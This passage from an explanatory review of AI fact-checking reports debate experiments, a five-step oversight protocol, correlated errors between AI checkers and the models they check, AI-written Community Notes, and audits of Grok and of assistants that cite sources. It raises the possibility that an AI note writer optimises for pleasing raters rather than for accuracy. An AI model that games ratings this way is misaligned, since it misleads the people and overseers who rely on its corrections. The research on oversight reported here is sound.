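| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered readers' trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised trust somewhat less than a right one lowered it. The newer chatbot helped readers overall because it was usually right, and there is little sign that readers had become better at spotting its mistakes. It had also been instructed to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, so it would probably do worse on claims that nobody had checked.

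### Debate between models

Debate is another way to stop a person from simply accepting a verdict. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that a falsehood is harder to defend when an opponent is trying to expose it. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 68 judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o, both supplied with reference sources, argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

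Debate helped both groups by about seven points. With a single adviser, sceptical judges improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, while mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to about 56%. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, and only 49.3% of those judgements stayed right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics drawn from little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the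 percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap at the end could be due to chance.

A weighted vote among human judges who had read the debate was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before reading it, but group discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy further. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

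Neither study included judges who only read the evidence, so neither can show that the arguing helped. Jain and colleagues did compare evidence alone with arguments, and quotations clearly beat opposing checks (73.3% against 64.9%). But the opposing checks were a weak form of debate, because the two sides never answered each other, the model had no training in arguing a case, and raters had twice as much text to read as in any other group. Raters did not over-rely on the opposing checks, perhaps because they ignored them.

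The protocols differ a good deal in what they ask of the judge:

| Protocol | The judge's task | Minutes per claim | Accuracy without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a verdict (Si and colleagues) | Decide whether to believe it | 1.0 | 59%, 74% |
| Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | Read up to ten paragraphs and reach a verdict | 2.5 | 59%, 73% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | Weigh the evidence, following links where needed | – | 67%, 73% |
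| Live debate (Rahman and colleagues) | Question two advocates and choose between them | 11 | 63%, 70% |
| Written debate (Carro and colleagues) | Read a short exchange and choose a side | – | 41%, 58% |

The protocols can't be ranked by accuracy because they were tested on different claims with different judges. But a judge in a live debate takes about four times as long on each claim as a judge reading passages, which is hard to justify for ordinary factual sentences. Debate makes more sense when the evidence is long or technical and the judge needs someone to point out what matters.

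Showing people arguments on both sides can also help without a full debate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged AI answers to difficult exam problems. Of the answers they accepted, 47.3% were wrong when they saw only the answer, and 40.9% were wrong when they also saw arguments for and against it. This is suggestive at best, because each group had only 25 people and the study used exam problems rather than factual claims.

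### A protocol in five steps

These results, together with fact-checkers' own habits, suggest a procedure for checking a long answer, such as a chatbot's report on the Norland economy.

1. Split the answer into statements that someone can check separately, but leave single facts whole. Jain and colleagues' AI rater did this internally. They did not test whether splitting helps human raters, and the results for models are mixed.
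2. Have an AI check each statement many times, and accept its verdict where the attempts largely agree. Jain and colleagues tested this step, and it accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. It works only if confidence tracks accuracy, so an overseer should set the threshold on a separate labelled sample.
3. Give the remaining statements to people, with quotations and links but no verdict. The same study tested this too. It seems to help beginners and makes little difference to practised raters.
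4. Accept a statement as supported only if two sources that don't depend on each other back it, or if only one relevant source exists. None of these oversight experiments tested this rule. The DeepMind assistant had to cite evidence for each claim, but not from independent sources. Because models often mistake copies for confirmation, a person would have to trace where the reports came from.
5. Where two independent judgements disagree, ask another person who has seen neither.

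Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a version of the fifth step in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. They simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, including medical images, hotel reviews and DeVerna and colleagues' headlines. The method was 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. On the headlines, the gain was 3.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.9, and the method used an average of 1.48 people per headline.

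The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own opinion only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than showing people the AI's advice. It is therefore a good choice when the AI is usually right, but a poor one for the statements that reach people in step three, where the DeepMind rater was right only 60.5% of the time. At that stage, the second opinion should come from another person. If errors were independent, three people with quotations (each 73.3% accurate) would reach the right majority verdict about 82% of the time, compared with about 77% for two such people and that AI.

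### When the checker makes the same mistakes

These experiments give an AI much of the checking, but it may share the errors of the model it checks, since both may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. In the DeepMind study, for example, a Gemini model checked sentences from Google's own chatbot. Repeating the check 50 times doesn't help, because a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time and receive full confidence.

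Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of those claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, so the second model would miss about half of the false claims the first one accepted.

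The usual remedy is to choose a checker from another company, but this helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, mainly by reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. In the example, cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 4.2%, so it matters more that a checker is accurate than that it is different.

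Adding more checkers runs into the same problem. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

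Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. More capable models also make fewer errors, so the number of errors they share can still fall, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a disputed answer is right.

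An overseer can catch some shared errors without reference answers by asking both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "unemployment in Norland is higher than in 2020" and "unemployment in Norland is no higher than in 2020". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written verdicts. It can't expose an error when both models consistently accept the same false statement and reject its opposite.

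Their models judged claims without looking anything up. A checker that reads the statistics office's table depends less on what it learned in training. Search should therefore reduce shared errors, unless both models find the same inaccurate page. How much it reduces them is an open question.

People are a more independent check than a second model, but not a fully independent one. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time, presumably because those cases were hard for everyone. The protocol also never sends people the statements on which the AI is confidently wrong. An overseer could fix that by having skilled raters check a random sample of the accepted statements. In the DeepMind data, a sample of 100 would have contained about eight errors.

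## Fact-checking by AI in everyday use

People already use AI to check photographs, posts and news reports, mostly without labelled samples to measure how often it is wrong. Mike Caulfield, who wrote the SIFT guide and taught lateral reading for years, gives one of the most enthusiastic accounts of such use.

### An agent that worked overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built in about a month and tuned on a couple of hundred examples. In November he ran it overnight on 82 photographs from X, some authentic and some fake, and it finished the next morning.

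One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent could not read the hidden watermark that marks the picture as AI-generated, so it searched for other evidence. It found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also reported that the shelf behind the boy held Xbox copies of the game, which did not go on sale until June 2005. The interview contradicts the whole story, but the Xbox copies refute only the date, since somebody could have misdated a real photograph.

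Another picture showed the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 newspaper photograph from a film set. The pose and car are the same, but in the original Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. Finding the original is one of the habits Caulfield taught students.

Caulfield calls the 82 checks brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. He still expects the profession to thrive, but adds the condition that the output "requires human validation".

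Caulfield was evaluating his own tool. He read all the reports but published only a few, gave no count of errors, and doesn't say how many of the cited sources he opened. He may have missed errors, because people who read an AI's reasoning tend to follow it even when it is wrong. The sample is also small. Even if all 82 checks were right, the true error rate on similar photographs could be as high as 3.6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Another fact-checker could produce a better estimate by researching a random selection of the photographs without seeing the agent's reports.

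### What fact-checking organisations hand over

Most organisations expect less from AI than Caulfield does. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026. Just over half had built AI tools into their work. They used AI mainly for research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), and much less for writing or editing (30.7%). Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier. The survey came nine months before Caulfield's experiment, so some organisations may have changed their minds since.

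Panellists at GlobalFact, the fact-checkers' annual conference, had similarly mixed views in June. They agreed that AI could rescue their workflow but could also get in the way of finding the truth (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

Full Fact has evidence for the second view. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their fact-check of it. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, most of them about pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

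The companies objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. These are fair points, but using a developer interface doesn't always make a model look worse. In the study of Grok described below, the developer versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. By then Full Fact had published its articles, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have answered beforehand.

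### AI-written notes on X

X displays Community Notes, short corrections with sources, beneath misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed this division of labour earlier that year.

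Two evaluations seem to disagree about how well the AI notes perform. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers every AI note up to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts.

| Evaluation | AI notes | Displayed | Human notes | Displayed |
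|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 31,464 | 18.0% | 392,451 | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | 1,614 | 13.1% | 1,332 | 18.0% |

Neither comparison is quite fair. The AI programs write about posts that users have already questioned, while people write about any post. In R Street's data, about 18% of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 11%. Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias, against AI notes. On posts with both kinds of note, people had usually written first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and X marks down notes with few ratings.

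Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), though the difference in how many notes would have been displayed could be due to chance. In a separate analysis of individual ratings, centrist and left-leaning raters rated the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100, and right-leaning raters rated them about 1 point higher. So raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human notes on the same posts.

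Raters' main complaint about AI notes is that they correct things that need no correction. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, 50.6% gave "note not needed" as a reason, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Professional fact-checkers start by choosing which claims to check, but most laboratory tests skip this step by supplying the claims.

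In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Its largest feed supplied 682,889 posts that month. A first model kept 17% of them, the writing models drafted notes for 76,787, and notes on 8,981 passed further checks. X displayed notes on 946 of those. One of the checks compares screenshots of a note's sources with the post, to confirm that a source cited as a picture's original contains that picture.

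These figures measure whether raters found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. The Community Writer learned from past ratings, uses models that predict ratings to filter its drafts, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Such a system would achieve a high success rate whether it had become more accurate or only better at pleasing raters. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI programs could write notes. Measuring the accuracy of the AI notes would require repeating that kind of check on them.

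Having a few AI contributors write so many of the notes is also a risk. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. If one of them has a blind spot, a large share of the corrections on X will have it too. Human raters can reject bad notes, but rating can't supply notes that were never written.

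### Asking Grok

Many X users ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true instead of waiting for a Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges and found that 54.4% of the prompts were requests for verification or context. In a sample from January and February 2026, *Fact-check?* counted about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post with a displayed Community Note.

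Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand compared the public Grok bot with hired fact-checkers in *@Grok Is This True?* In an early version, with 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with one another (64.0%). In a later version with 188 posts, which *Fact-check?* cites, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. More than half of the narrowing came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. Grok came close to matching professionals in the later version, but this is a low standard because professionals themselves find these posts hard to label.

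Grok's answers also give users little to check. *Fact-check?* used a language model to classify the answers and found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. A fact-checker who cited unnamed reports in this way would break the IFCN's rules.

Users may believe AI fact-checks. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. When participants knew that an answer came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity, a rival assistant.

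*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 291 Americans saw six headlines in simulated posts, with labels crediting the fact-check to either AI or people. Participants trusted the two about equally overall. They thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at comparing evidence from several sources. They also preferred some explanation to none.

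The study measured participants' reactions to labels, not the quality of real checks. The division of labour they imagined is already out of date, since Caulfield's agent worked mostly by comparing sources. A checker who relies on surface features such as suspicious wording is reading vertically.

### Audits of assistants that cite their sources

A citation helps only if the source supports the statement. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content, regardless of language, country or product. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28%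 of the time. The test was hard because NewsGuard chose claims that were false and current, so this is not the error rate on ordinary questions.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, looked at citations of videos, which are tedious for users to check. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 questions on medicine, economics and general knowledge, and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. Three other models then judged whether the transcript, title and description of the cited video supported each of 11,943 claims.

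| Judge | Unsupported claims, lowest and highest by subject |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% |

The judges mostly disagreed about exaggeration. GPT-5.2 rejected many claims that were more certain or more sweeping than the video, while the other two mainly rejected details, such as an exact date, that appeared nowhere in the text. Direct contradictions were rare. Some of the missing details may have been on screen. In a follow-up, a judge that could also watch the videos accepted about 125 more claims in a sample of 997, half of which had previously counted as unsupported. The increase equals roughly a quarter of the unsupported half.

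Like LLM-AggreFact, the audit leaves out the question a lateral reader would ask, which is who made the source.

### Earlier fact-checks and what happens if they stop

Caulfield writes that many of his agent's checks relied on older fact-checking work. Some of the "new" photographs had been debunked ten years earlier. He considers this reliance normal and valuable. Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact are among the sites that AI-written Community Notes cite most.

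During the war in Iran in 2026, Grok relied heavily on Factnameh, ASL19's small Persian-language fact-checking service. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the attack, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times, in 17 languages. Many of these mentions concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school, while other accounts claimed that the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19 was counting citations of its own work and looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the figures don't show how often Grok answered without citing a fact-check.

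Full Fact's trial gives a better idea of the effect because its reporters asked the models the same questions before and after publication. Every model that had treated the fake Ryanair picture as real answered correctly after the article appeared. However, two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. Some corrections might have happened anyway as other coverage appeared, but several answers cited Full Fact directly.

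Benchmarks tend to hide this dependence. Models can look up published checks today, so a test that blocks fact-checking sites, as OpenFC's did, may underestimate how useful they are now. Leaving the sites open may overestimate how well the same models would perform if fewer people published checks.

Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted ten new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped. The total fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in mid-2026, so most have survived. But 38.3% of the organisations in the IFCN's survey cut full-time staff in 2025, and the share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%.

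The checking of old hoaxes would probably be affected least, because the published checks remain available as long as somebody keeps the websites running. The checking of new claims would be affected most, particularly in languages with few fact-checkers. Factnameh is the only Persian-language organisation that has signed the IFCN's code, so it would be hard to replace. AI systems might then start citing one another's checks, and a mistake repeated by several systems could look like independent agreement.

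Volunteers might not fill the gap. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after X introduced Grok than expected from the earlier trend, though something else could have caused the drop. R Street found no similar drop after AI note writers arrived, when people still wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month.

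AI could also offset the losses by reducing the work each new check takes. In the Bieber and Cena cases, Caulfield's agent cited an interview, a company announcement and a newspaper photograph instead of an earlier fact-check. But the agent still relied on people having interviewed Gomez and photographed Cena.

Running Caulfield's agent twice on the same new photographs, once with fact-checking sites blocked, would show how much the agent depends on those sites. Fact-checking organisations get little from AI companies in return for their work. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the IFCN's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company. The survey also found that 14.6% blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.
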